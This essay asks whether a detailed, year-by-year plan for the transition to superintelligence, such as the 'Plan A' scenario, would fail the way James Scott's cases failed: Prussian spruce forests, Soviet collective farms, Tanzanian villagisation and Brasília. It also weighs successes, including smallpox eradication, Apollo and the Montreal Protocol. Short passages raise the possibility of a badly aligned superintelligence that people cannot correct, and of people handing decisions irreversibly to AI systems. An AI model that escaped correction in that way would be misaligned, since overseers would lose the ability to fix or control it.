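# High modernism, the knowledge problem and detailed plans for the AI transition

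## What is the argument against designing the end of the AI transition?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of the people who expect them to succeed want a designed endgame, which is a plan for the transition that specifies in advance who builds superintelligence, under what limits, and what political and economic order should follow. Critics think nobody knows enough to write such a plan. They draw mostly on the political scientist James Scott, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper, and they expect a grand design for AI to go wrong in the same way collective farms and planned cities did.

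The two sides clashed in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a small team of forecasters, published *AI 2040*. It sets out "Plan A", a year-by-year account of a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, an essayist who wrote parts of it, introduced it on the blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). "It's increasingly clear that nobody has a plan," he wrote, for the case in which AI matters as much as its builders expect. He wrote that people only suggest regulating a little more or a little less, or say they will "react to things as they come up". Alexander thinks events may move too fast for that. He also thinks that regulating or reacting requires knowing what to aim for, and that hardly anyone can picture AI going well. Following the economist Milton Friedman,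 he adds that real political change comes in crises and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to the idea of a "big ex ante 'plan'". The AI Futures Project quotes him at length in its rebuttal, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). Krier objects to step-by-step guides reasoned out from first principles, but not to preparing. He says governments draft strategies all the time and usually keep their options open when they do. A step-by-step guide might work for a narrow question, but for something as wide as AI and the economy he thinks it comes to resemble "the worst versions of dirigiste central planning", or planning directed by the state. He would rather muddle through, handling AI by successive small responses to problems as they appear, with no agreed end state. He makes an exception for a few risks, such as engineered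 diseases, that call for precaution.

The rebuttal describes Plan A as "extremely iterative" rather than defending central planning, with "ten years muddling and figuring safety out on the fly" before anyone builds a superintelligence. One reader objected that, for technology in general, hardly anyone would call holding back progress the policy most friendly to trial and error. Answering another reader, one of the plan's authors conceded that "there's a sense in which any regulation is 'central planning'", but said the plan's tradable permits were about the most market-friendly way to regulate. Both sides therefore claim to favor trial and error, and the word "plan" is being used for too many different things.

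People want to settle the ending beforehand because of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to hold the aims its makers intend and to keep acting on them when nobody can check. Current alignment methods are still imperfect. A company can retrain or withdraw a badly aligned current model, but people might have no way to correct a badly aligned superintelligence. No system in December 2026 meets the definition of superintelligence, but the strongest models work as agents that often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

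### Outcomes, steps and rules

Some plans fix an outcome and say little about the route. Krier recalls that in 2018, when he worked for the British government, a prominent AI safety organisation told him that the task was to solve alignment and "then simply hand it to the UN to implement everywhere". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers a more careful version for the case where the US government takes over the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Its priorities include planning from the beginning for the world after AGI and keeping the freedom to turn away from rapid development if the evidence indicates that nobody can do it safely.

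Other plans fix a sequence of steps, often with dates. Plan A is the fullest example, although it says it will "obviously never happen exactly as we laid out". It compares itself with the plans for the Normandy landings. Events soon departed from those plans, but Plan A suggests the landings would have been hopeless without them.

Another option is to fix only rules about what anyone may do, what everyone must disclose, and what happens if someone crosses a line. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed something close to this during the argument over Plan A. The blogger Zvi (2026) reprints the proposal in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Under it, people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't would agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or a super-pandemic. Both camps would become much more willing to slow AI down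 if enough of the triggers occurred within some period. Both could sign because the first camp expects the triggers to occur and the second expects that they never will. Zvi would love such a deal but doubts that anyone could make it hold, given how many supposed red lines people have already rushed past.

Actual proposals mix the three. In a comment under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an author of Plan A describes its international side as openness about research plus mutually assured compute destruction, which lets rival powers knock out one another's AI hardware. Beyond that, nations would "muddle through and handle things on a case by case basis". The rules at the centre of Plan A are therefore fairly loose, even though every chapter of the scenario has a date.

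The objection that planners know too little is most serious for a sequence of steps, because each step depends on the earlier ones having gone roughly as expected. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of going as written, the whole sequence will go as written about 35 per cent of the time. When the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first read Plan A, he similarly thought that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that this reflected a very hard problem, and that the plan was the best on offer. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes course. If planners can rewrite step four after seeing the result of step three, a failed step may delay them but leave the aim within reach. The strength of the objection therefore depends a good deal on how much of the plan its makers can revise, and on whether they would notice that they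 should.

The more detail a plan gives about the outcome it aims for, the more exposed it is to the knowledge problem. Aiming for a peaceful world in which several powers share the benefits of AI takes little foresight. Alexander reports that Plan A's supplementary papers go as far as the type of auction for deciding who gets how many galaxies. Planning at that level of detail requires considerably more foresight.

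The argument is weakest against rules, because the people who write them don't need to know what others will do under them. But rule-writers must still choose something to measure, such as unemployment or computer chips, and what they leave out may turn out to matter. A rule can also be drastic in itself. Plan A would make AI companies open their research to public view. A reader of the rebuttal called this "a very big upfront change", and someone could fairly regard it as fixing too much in advance.

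### The argument in premises

Set out as a chain, the critics' case runs like this:

1. Comprehensive schemes for reordering a society fail when the people in charge act on simplified knowledge of it.
2. The knowledge that such a scheme needs is dispersed among many people, or tacit (people use it but cannot fully state it), or not yet in existence.
3. A detailed endgame for AI needs knowledge of this sort.
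4. So a detailed endgame for AI will fail, or will do harm as its makers try to force it through.

Scott supports premise 1 in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where he argues that grand schemes become disasters when a state with the power to coerce imposes a simplified design on people too weak to resist it. He calls the confidence behind such schemes high modernism, the belief that experts can redesign society and nature from above by scientific principles. His claim is narrower than premise 1. He denies making "a blanket case" against planning, and he says state simplification made possible public health measures and relief for the poor as well as tyranny. He also writes that high modernism could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. An AI treaty that legislatures could amend and companies could fight in court would only partly meet his conditions for disaster.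 An AI project that one government ran in secret, under emergency powers, would come much closer to meeting them.

Two separate claims support Premise 2. The first is that the needed knowledge is dispersed. Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces held by separate people, so no single mind can have all of it. The second is that some of the needed knowledge does not exist yet. Popper (1957) argues in *The Poverty of Historicism* that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history and that nobody can predict today what people will first discover tomorrow.

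Hayek regarded all economic activity as planning. He objected to one authority planning for the whole system instead of many people planning for themselves. Muddling through also involves planning in this sense, because each AI company has its own plan, but there is no plan for all of them together.

Scott's argument differs from Hayek's. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy (2010) points out that Scott's planners reshape society, sometimes breaking it, until they can know it, and that they often learn enough for their administrative purposes. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning that officials have simplified and standardised something so that a central authority can see, count and control it. This complicates premise 2, because planners can reduce the knowledge they need by changing the thing they are planning. Under Plan A, for instance, the two governments would move nearly all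 AI chips into licensed data centres where each side's auditors could inspect them. Hayek's objection applies only weakly to counting chips in a known building, but Scott's question about what people lose when officials rearrange things to count them still applies. Scott also does not accept the free-market remedy usually associated with Hayek. He writes that large-scale capitalism flattens local variety just as the state does, except that for capitalists the simplification has to be profitable.

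None of the three wrote about superintelligence, so premise 3 has to rest on evidence about AI. An endgame's designer could learn some of what they need to know by inspection. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide. Practitioners hold other parts of this knowledge. A reader of Zvi who works on deploying AI in businesses says that liability, procurement, tacit knowledge and organisational inertia seem negligible until someone gets down to the details, but take a lot of human effort to get through. An outsider who forecasts how fast AI will change the economy has to guess at these obstacles. Some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet. No one knows how to align a superintelligence, and Plan A sets aside roughly a decade for finding out.

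Krier's best argument is that people need to develop a technology as they go in order to understand it. If the world had paused at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, researchers would know far less about AI systems than they do now. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts the point about GPT-2 and says this is why it wants companies to keep building more capable systems, up to the limit of what people can control, before any pause. That is a fair reply about timing, but the project still concedes that the needed knowledge will come from building these systems, so a designer who fixes the limit or the date today is guessing at results that do not exist yet. Premise 3 seems right for the parts of an endgame that depend on those results and weak for the parts that mainly involve inspection.

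Some objections to Plan A do not depend on this argument. Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken the deal, but cannot give either state a reason to stay in it as technology, leaders and relative power change. Planners would still face this problem if they had perfect information.

The argument needs two more claims to get from premises 1 to 3 to the conclusion. One is that the plan's makers cannot correct it as they learn. The plan's defenders deny this. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a cautious decade spent on, among other things, "keeping the whole thing reversible". But the plan is reversible at best until about 2040, when governments in the scenario give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons.

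The argument also lacks a comparative claim. Even if a designed endgame would go badly, that is a reason to reject it only if muddling through would go less badly, and premises 1 to 3 don't address that. Krier fears the state more than the companies, because past horrors came more often from government than from commerce. Zvi expects that if nobody steers, competition will push people to hand one decision after another to AI systems until no one can take those decisions back. Which of them is closer to right depends heavily on how capable AI becomes and how soon, which Scott, Hayek and Popper don't help us predict. Buterin says he has no idea which world he is living in. He would side with Plan A's detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, but would lean towards the planners if he were confident that superintelligence is due by 2030, because he thinks their scheme is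 naive "but every other option is naive squared".

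## What went wrong in the schemes James Scott studied?

The critics' historical evidence comes mostly from Scott, who came to the subject of planning indirectly. He first wanted to know why states have so often been hostile to people who move around, such as nomads, runaway slaves and farmers who clear a new patch of hillside every few years. He came to think that officials wanted these people to settle down because a population that is hard to find is hard to tax, conscript or police. He then turned to permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, all of which made a country more legible to its rulers in the capital.

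Scott likens official records to abridged maps. A tax map leaves out nearly everything about a piece of land except who owes tax on it, which is enough to collect the tax. But officials can also use their power to change the land until it matches the map. If the law recognises only the owner in the register, villagers who used to share a field may lose any right to it. Most of the schemes in the book went wrong when officials began remaking the country to fit their records.

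### German forestry

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony noticed they were running short of wood. Felling had depleted many of the old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, which the crown relied on for income. Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into one plot for each year a tree took to grow, then cut one plot a year. This method relied on plots of equal size holding equal amounts of timber, which they didn't.

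Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters learned to measure the timber in a forest. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, one of the pioneers, sent assistants walking side by side through a sample plot to mark every tree with a nail in one of five colours, according to its size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so foresters could use the number left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained, and then estimate roughly how much timber the whole forest would yield. Mathematicians then calculated the wood in a standard tree of each size, checked their figures against real trees and helped to produce tables of expected growth.

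The tables covered only saleable wood. They left out the leaves that villagers fed to their animals and the thatch, fruit, resin, charcoal and medicines that people took from the woods. They also left out insects, fungi and soil. These omissions mattered little while the tables only described the forest, but foresters then began planting new forests to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Norway spruce or Scotch pine replaced the broadleaf trees that had made up about three-quarters of the old forest.

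The first crop was a great success, though peasants lost their grazing and medicines. The plantations reversed the decline in the wood supply, matured faster and earned more. Crews with little experience could look after them by following a few written rules. Foresters could also run experiments, because the effects of a fertiliser were easy to see in a wood of identical trees. By the end of the nineteenth century, most forestry schools in Europe and the United States taught the German approach, and the British had hired a German to manage the forests of India and Burma.

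The second crop was disappointing. According to one account that Scott quotes, production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott argues that the first spruces had lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest. When the foresters cleared away dead wood and litter, they removed much of what replenished that soil. Rows of trees of the same age and species were also vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialise in such trees.

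The damage took about a century to show clearly because a single crop could take eighty years to mature. Most of the people who planted the first spruces would have died before anyone could judge the second crop. Anyone who checked in the meantime would have correctly reported good results, because the timber was there. The tables didn't record soil, so a forest that was depleting its soil looked the same on paper as one that was growing well. By the time the damage was clear, foresters around the world had copied the method.

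German foresters were also among the first to notice the problem and try to fix it. They put up nesting boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees, brought back several species of spider, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren tended. But they kept planting a single species of conifer, and Scott reports mixed results.

### Soviet collective farms

The foresters wanted revenue, but the planners who interest Scott most wanted to remake whole societies for the good of the people in them. He describes their high modernism as a faith that drew on the prestige of science but lacked its habit of doubt. It had followers on the left and the right. In December 1928, three American farming experts spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a wheat farm of some 500,000 acres for the Soviet Union. The farm they later set up near Rostov-on-Don grew plenty of wheat in its early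 years but failed as a business. Scott attributes the failure to local conditions the plan had ignored, including the soil, weather, roads and workers.

The Soviet government soon tried something similar across the country. Stalin needed grain to feed the new factory towns and to pay for foreign machinery. Before the revolution, landlords and large peasant farms had supplied nearly three-quarters of the grain that reached the market. Peasants had since divided up much of that land, and they ate more of what they grew. Officials had no reliable land map or census to help tax them. So from the winter of 1929–30 the party forced peasants into large collective farms, where officials could more easily give orders and collect grain. Stalin sent 25,000 party members from the towns and factories to carry this out.

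The planners thought in acres, tractors and quotas. An official in the Urals complained in March 1930 that twelve agronomists had spent twenty days drawing up a production plan for a commune that did not exist, without going out to the fields. Elsewhere planners divided 80,000 hectares on a map into 32 equal square farms, ignoring the villages, rivers, hills and swamps. One farm later received sowing orders that doubled the area of its hay fields by counting private plots and quicksand.

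When Scott was writing in the 1990s, estimates of the deaths from Soviet collectivisation and the famine that followed ranged from three or four million to more than twenty million. The country lost more than half its livestock, and for the next half-century the yields of many crops stagnated or fell below the levels of the 1920s. The scheme did achieve its main purpose, which the historians Scott relies on agree was to seize grain. The state took about 63 per cent of the 1931 harvest, and it broke the villages' power to resist.

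The collective farms did fairly well with wheat, rye and other grains but badly with fruit, vegetables, eggs and dairy products, most of which came from their members' tiny private plots. Scott explains the difference by comparing wheat with raspberries. Wheat needs little attention between sowing and harvest, and it stores well. Raspberries need the right soil, yearly pruning and several pickings by hand, and they can spoil within hours if packed too tightly.

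Growing raspberries takes a good deal of what Scott calls metis, which he defines as knowledge that people acquire "only by long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks" (quoted in Programmable Mutter's essay *High Modernism made our world*). He contrasts metis with techne, knowledge that someone can set down completely in rules and principles. A manual could teach much of what a wheat farmer needs to know, but it would not make anyone good at growing raspberries.

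Scott thinks that every formal plan depends on metis, or practical know-how, including plans that leave no room for it. Workers can bring a factory nearly to a halt just by following all the rules. Scott describes two East German factories that could not have met their quotas without a pair of fairly junior employees in each, whose jobs were not on the official staff chart. In each pair, one kept the old machines running and made poor materials go further, and the other drove around the country swapping soap powder, wine and cosmetics for spare parts.

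### Villages in Tanzania

Tanzania is in some ways a better test of the argument, because it is harder to blame the result on cruelty. The president, Julius Nyerere, meant well and ran a fairly weak state. At independence, about 11 million of Tanzania's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the land. Nyerere wanted them to live in ujamaa villages, socialist cooperatives where the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. For years he insisted that nobody should have to join one. In December 1973, disappointed with the results, he made village living compulsory.

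By 1976 the campaign had moved at least five million people. Officials threatened to withhold famine relief from people who refused to move, and police burned or pulled down houses. In a trial run in 1970 the planning teams had one day for each village, and the national campaign gave them even less time.

Administrators liked sites beside main roads, which were easy to reach and inspect, and houses in straight lines. They paid less attention to the land. About 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid ground that could not support permanent farming, so people had to walk a long way to usable fields and could not guard their crops against pests. Agricultural officers also wanted one crop per field, in neat rows, although many farmers had grown coffee among bananas and beans. Evidence was already building that some of these mixtures were productive and ecologically sound, but a single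 crop was much easier to inspect.

Scott blames the campaign for damaging farming so badly that the country had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. The campaign can explain only part of those imports, because nationwide compulsion did not begin until December 1973.

Official figures made Tanzania's villagization campaign look like a success. Nyerere announced that about 13 million people were living in 7,684 villages, and that some 70 per cent of the population had moved home in about three years. But officials competed to report high totals because their careers depended on them. They could count a few truckloads of angry people beside some surveyors' stakes as a village, and in a few regions they had only relabelled existing villages. Nyerere saw the campaign mostly through these reports, so he relied on people with strong reasons to hide its failure.

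Tanzanians coped with villagisation by running away, smuggling, trading outside the official system, and neglecting the communal fields in favour of their own plots. Many villages eventually split the communal field into one small plot per household. Scott thinks this resistance, along with the state's weakness, made villagisation far less destructive in practice than in theory.

Some of what happened came from officials' desire for control rather than their ignorance. In 1960 young activists in the remote district of Songea had begun setting up communal villages, each with its own way of working. There were eventually fifteen. Nyerere praised one as a place where people could see rural socialism in action, and neighbouring villages envied its school and milling cooperative. Then the government ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco. The villagers protested because they thought it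 was a lot of work for no profit. In 1968 the ruling party banned their association and seized its assets. Scott admits it is hard to tell whether the villages could have paid their way without outside money, but officials closed down a voluntary version of their own policy because they could not control it.

### Brasília

Juscelino Kubitschek, Brazil's president from 1956 to 1961, promised fifty years of progress in five. His favourite project was Brasília, a new capital on an empty plateau nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The state owned all the land, so the architects Lucio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer had no existing neighbourhoods to work around. They followed the ideas of the architect Le Corbusier, who wanted to separate homes, work, shopping and traffic and to abolish the street as a place where people gather. Each residential block had about 360 apartments, with its own nursery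 and elementary school. Each resident got 25 square metres of green space, which was then an international ideal.

The plan for Brasília got rid of traffic jams, but also of street corners, cafés and small squares. People who moved there complained that it was a city without crowds, and they coined the word *brasilite*, or "Brasília-itis", for how this made them feel. When the anthropologist James Holston, whose study Scott relies on, asked a class of nine-year-olds to draw a home, none drew an apartment building, although most lived in one.

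Scott takes his explanation from Jane Jacobs, whose 1961 book on American cities accused planners of assuming that a place that looks orderly must work well. In her part of New York, a delicatessen owner kept a drawer for keys that neighbours left for their guests. A planner would not think to provide this service, and a district zoned only for housing has no delicatessen to offer it.

Brasília's planners also assumed that the more than 60,000 construction workers would build the city and then leave it to the civil servants. The workers stayed, built houses on land they did not own, and organised to demand services and legal title. By 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in unplanned settlements, while the planned city held less than half of the 557,000 people intended for it. Many of the poor travelled long distances each day to work in the centre, and Scott argues that the planned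 city could not have survived without the settlements around it.

### When a bad plan becomes a disaster

Nobody starved because of Brasília, although its designers were about as sure of themselves as the Soviet planners. Scott accounts for such differences with four conditions. "All four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster," he writes:

1. Officials simplify and rearrange nature and society so that they can administer them.
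2. The people behind the scheme hold a high-modernist ideology.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design through.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

Stalin's campaign met all of these conditions. Nyerere's state was weaker and less brutal, and people could evade it. In Brasília, the squatters got what they wanted largely because politicians wanted their votes.

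These conditions explain how much harm a scheme can do. Scott separately argues that the plans failed because a plan always leaves out things that a working farm or city needs. A plan can therefore fail in a democracy too, but voters and courts will usually force its makers to change it before anyone dies.

Scott also accepts that central direction can be the best way to do some jobs, such as exploring space, controlling floods, building aircraft or stopping epidemics. He writes that nineteenth-century doctors and engineers often did know better than the people who blocked them, and that everyone now benefits from some of their schemes. But he thinks central direction works badly for tasks like surgery or cooking a really good meal, where so much depends on the particular case.

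Scott offers planners four rules of thumb. They should take small steps and look at the results of each before planning the next. They should prefer changes that are easy to undo. They should plan on surprises, for example by preparing farmland so that it can grow any of several crops. And they should plan on human inventiveness, assuming that people who join a project later will know how to improve it.

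Programmable Mutter finds Scott's criticism much stronger than his alternative, and Scott's rules leave a lot open. Small steps help only if the results of one arrive before the next is due. A Prussian forester who planted one small wood with spruce as an experiment would have seen it flourish for the rest of his life. He would have done better to keep some of the old mixed forest, which would have protected him even if he couldn't predict what would go wrong. Scott makes a similar point in discussing reversibility, where he quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold's advice to "keep all the parts".

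A small step also has to resemble the large one to be a useful test. Tanzania ran many pilot schemes in the 1960s, as the rules seem to recommend, but one influential scheme had 300 settlers, four bulldozers, nine tractors and about fifteen administrators and specialists. Officials could not have learned from it how an ordinary village would get on.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Scott chose failed schemes because he wanted to explain why they failed, so his cases cannot show how often large plans fail. He drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's major experiment in regional development, but cut it to shorten the book. Readers have still found a general lesson about planning in the book. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, expects every economist to see it as the last stage in the long fight of Hayek's Austrian school against central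 planning.

The Soviet case is hard to use as evidence about planners' ignorance because so many things went wrong at once. Scott himself lists Trofim Lysenko's mistaken biology, Stalin's obsessions, the Second World War and the weather. People also starved largely because officials deliberately took their grain, so the death toll is poor evidence of what happens when planners know too little. The absurd sowing orders and the decades of stagnant yields are better evidence, although people working under compulsion had little reason to farm well whatever the planners knew.

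In Russia and Tanzania, planners could have learned much of what they were missing by asking local farmers. Tanzanian farmers had adapted successfully to new crops, new markets and changes in the climate over the two decades before villagisation. Nobody has long experience of living alongside a superintelligence, so the designers of an endgame have no practical knowledge of that kind, which Scott calls metis, to ignore. They could still ignore what nurses, engineers or AI researchers have learned from working with today's systems, and critics have a stronger argument when they point to that. Muddling through with AI is also not much like the customs Scott defends, because peasants had tested many of those over generations and no society has yet tested any way of living with superintelligence.

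The German forest is probably the closest parallel to the AI transition. Peasants could have told the foresters about grazing and medicines, but nobody understood what the spruces were doing to the soil, and scientists still did not fully understand it when Scott wrote. The mistake did not require a tyrant either. The foresters measured one thing, got more of it for about eighty years, and reasonably concluded that they were right. People designing an AI transition could make the same mistake with whatever they choose to measure, and so could a company with no plan beyond its next model.

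## Do large designed projects always fail?

Scott wrote about schemes that failed, and reviewers soon asked about the ones that worked. In *The Aestheticising Vice*, the economist Paul Seabright (1999) begins with a wealthy couple who bought a vineyard in the south of France in the early 1970s, having never made wine. Two professors told them that with the right vines and scientific methods it could match the best of Bordeaux. The couple followed the advice, and a French guide compared their first vintage with Château Lafite. Seabright finds that nobody who hears the start of this story expects it to end well. He thinks people enjoy seeing textbook knowledge fail, and that Scott's choice of stories reflects the same taste.

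### What Scott's reviewers object to

Seabright finds two arguments in the book. He accepts the first, which, like Jane Jacobs's, blames planners for taking a tidy appearance as proof that a system works. Le Corbusier, for instance, wanted his cities to look striking from the air. The other argument is that all systematic plans based on simplification fail. If that means only that they deliver less than their keenest supporters hoped, it is true of nearly everything. If it means that the world would have been better off without them, Seabright thinks modern farming and medicine show that it is wrong. He concedes that Scott never quite makes the stronger claim. But Scott does put scientific agriculture on the same list as Soviet collectivisation, which Seabright likens to saying that "Stalin and Delia Smith have both had problems with egg dishes". (Smith writes cookery books.)

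A defender can answer that Scott set out to explain only how "certain schemes" failed, as his subtitle says. That is a good defence of the book, but it helps less when someone cites the book against a new plan. They would still have to show that the plan resembles the failures more than it resembles the simplifying schemes Scott left out.

DeLong makes a similar complaint about the German forests. He asks why Scott didn't open with England, where farmers a century or so earlier had experimented systematically to find crop rotations that would keep land productive. But the English case may fit Scott's argument better than DeLong suggests, because the improvers mostly experimented on their own land and no ministry told every county what to sow. Parliament did take part, however, by enclosing common fields, often against the wishes of the people who used them.

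Both reviewers think Scott undervalues what standardisation has achieved. Seabright credits modern hygiene and public health with almost all of the fall in infant deaths, and complains that Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. DeLong defends the tasteless tomatoes that growers bred for machine picking, which people buy because they are cheap. Scott briefly acknowledges such gains. His defenders could add that the gains and losses often went to different people, as in the Prussian forests.

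The reviewers also accuse Scott of romanticising local knowledge. Seabright notes that folk medicine included bleeding people with leeches, and that villagers in some poor countries still cut umbilical cords with dirty sickles. DeLong doubts that practical know-how, or metis, is disappearing. He sees it in the flick of the wrist that gets a supermarket scanner to read a bar code, and in a lecturer's sense of having lost the audience. Scott agrees that some skills are no loss, such as scrubbing clothes on a stone in a river. His main claim is that every formal plan depends on metis, which could be true even if peasants were not wise. Neither review refutes this claim. But even if it is true, plenty of plans can succeed as long as they give the people carrying them out some freedom to improvise.

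### How smallpox eradication worked

Smallpox is a good test because both critics and defenders of large designed projects can claim some of the credit. One of Scott's examples of traditional medicine is variolation, in which healers put material from a patient's sores into the nose or skin of a healthy person. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, thinks it probably did little to stop epidemics, because few people received it and the doses varied. Eradicating the disease took a standard vaccine and a worldwide campaign.

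The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958. Little happened until 1966, when the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a ten-year plan with two votes to spare. D. A. Henderson, an American doctor, ran it. The interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) describes the plan as at first "little more than a theoretical hope". The plan aimed for zero cases worldwide, mainly by vaccinating at least 80 per cent of the people in each country so that the virus would run out of people to infect.

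The first problem was the smallpox vaccine. When WHO arranged independent tests in 1967, it concluded that no more than a tenth of the vaccine in use in affected countries met its standards. In West and Central Africa and in India, health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people in the census, and smallpox was still spreading. WHO wrote a production manual and sent experts to the laboratories, and within ten years nearly all the vaccine met those standards.

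The 80 per cent target was also a poor guide. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, reports that a 1969 survey in Central Java found more than 95 per cent of people vaccinated, yet there were over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Elsewhere, vaccinators reached high totals by repeatedly vaccinating the same schoolchildren. WHO's expert committee responded by raising the target to 100 per cent.

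A better method emerged during the Biafran war of 1967–70, when William Foege, an American missionary doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. Breman (2021) recalls in *Smallpox Eradication* that Foege vaccinated only patients' families and close contacts, and the outbreaks died out. Others developed this into a routine called surveillance and containment. Workers searched for cases and kept each patient at home, with food and a guard at the door. They traced and vaccinated everyone the patient had met, then everyone in the villages within five kilometres. They also warned people in the places where the patient might have caught or spread the disease.

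The 1966 plan already listed surveillance and containment as its second component, so a discovery in the field did not simply replace a bad plan from headquarters. Henderson thought that a vaccine able to survive tropical heat mattered even more. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi got rid of smallpox before they had set up containment. The programme mainly changed how it divided its effort, and some officials resisted even that. India's health authorities took a lot of persuading to stop relying on mass vaccination.

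In India, reports of new smallpox cases passed through several offices, which delayed and sometimes changed them. In some places health workers hid cases because they expected punishment for letting the disease spread. So 130,000 workers in India began searching for cases from house to house. Their first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in areas that had been reporting none. India had its last case a little over eighteen months after the first search. The world's last natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977, about ten months after the target date.

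WHO spent roughly $100 million, including donations, on the smallpox eradication programme between 1967 and 1979. The affected countries paid most of the rest, generally with little increase in their budgets. The United States alone had been spending $140 million a year to keep the disease out. The programme sometimes used force. An epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh described chasing villagers who ran away and breaking down their doors.

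WHO's campaign against malaria, which overlapped with the smallpox campaign, cost more than $2.5 billion from 1957 to 1975 and failed. Henderson, whom Cohen quotes, blamed planners who wanted it "conducted in an identical manner whatever the battlefield". Differences between the diseases weaken the comparison as evidence against rigid plans. Mosquitoes spread malaria, many carriers have no symptoms, and there was no vaccine, whereas a child could recognise smallpox from a picture. Henderson and Klepac counted one success among seven global eradication programmes by 2013, when the polio programme, planned to last twelve years, was in its twenty-fifth. Henderson also thought that smallpox eradication might have failed if it had started a year earlier or later.

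### Apollo, the atomic bomb and the ozone layer

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969, and the programme cost about $25 billion in the money of the time. The goal and the deadline never changed, but when Kennedy spoke NASA had not decided how to get there. Many of its engineers wanted to land one very large spacecraft, or to assemble a ship in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, wanted to leave the main ship circling the Moon and send down a small lander. He bypassed his superiors to argue for this in writing, and NASA adopted the idea in 1962. It then practised the necessary docking on the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA redesigned the capsule and flew no crews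 for more than a year and a half.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945 and aimed to build an atomic bomb, if possible before Germany had one. Nobody knew the best way to produce the uranium or plutonium, so the project's managers paid for several methods at once. In 1944 measurements at the Los Alamos laboratory showed that plutonium from reactors released too many stray neutrons for the planned design, in which a gun would fire one piece of plutonium into another. The bomb would have started reacting too early and fizzled. The laboratory gave up that design in July and reorganised around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. It tested an implosion bomb a year later.

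The Manhattan Project succeeded only in the sense that the bomb worked. Germany had already surrendered, the two bombs dropped on Japan killed more than 100,000 people, and governments had not agreed how to control the weapon afterwards. The United States proposed a plan for international control in 1946, but it was never adopted. Apollo and the Manhattan Project are therefore good evidence that governments can build a difficult machine on demand, but poor evidence that anyone can design the political order that follows, which a designed endgame also requires.

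The Montreal Protocol is closer to what many people want for AI, because it limits a profitable technology. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two years earlier and were still arguing about its cause. The treaty named the chemicals it covered and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. It also required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years, and let governments tighten the cuts on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty.

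Governments used that power quickly. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time, along with help from a fund that has received more than $4 billion, though companies bore much of the cost of switching themselves. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state around 2040. Compliance can be checked much sooner, because stations around the world measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists used these measurements to show that someone was making a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

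### How often large projects go to plan

Neither the four successes nor Scott's failures show how often large projects succeed. The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher whose database covers more than 16,000 projects, including dams, railways and computer systems. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that about 48 per cent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 per cent finish on budget and on time, and only 0.5 per cent finish on budget, on time and with the promised benefits.

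Flyvbjerg's earlier figures were worse. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he wrote that nine out of ten megaprojects went over budget. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, puts the chance of meeting each of the three targets at roughly one in ten and multiplies these chances to get one success in a thousand. This calculation assumes the three are independent, but projects that run late often cost more too.

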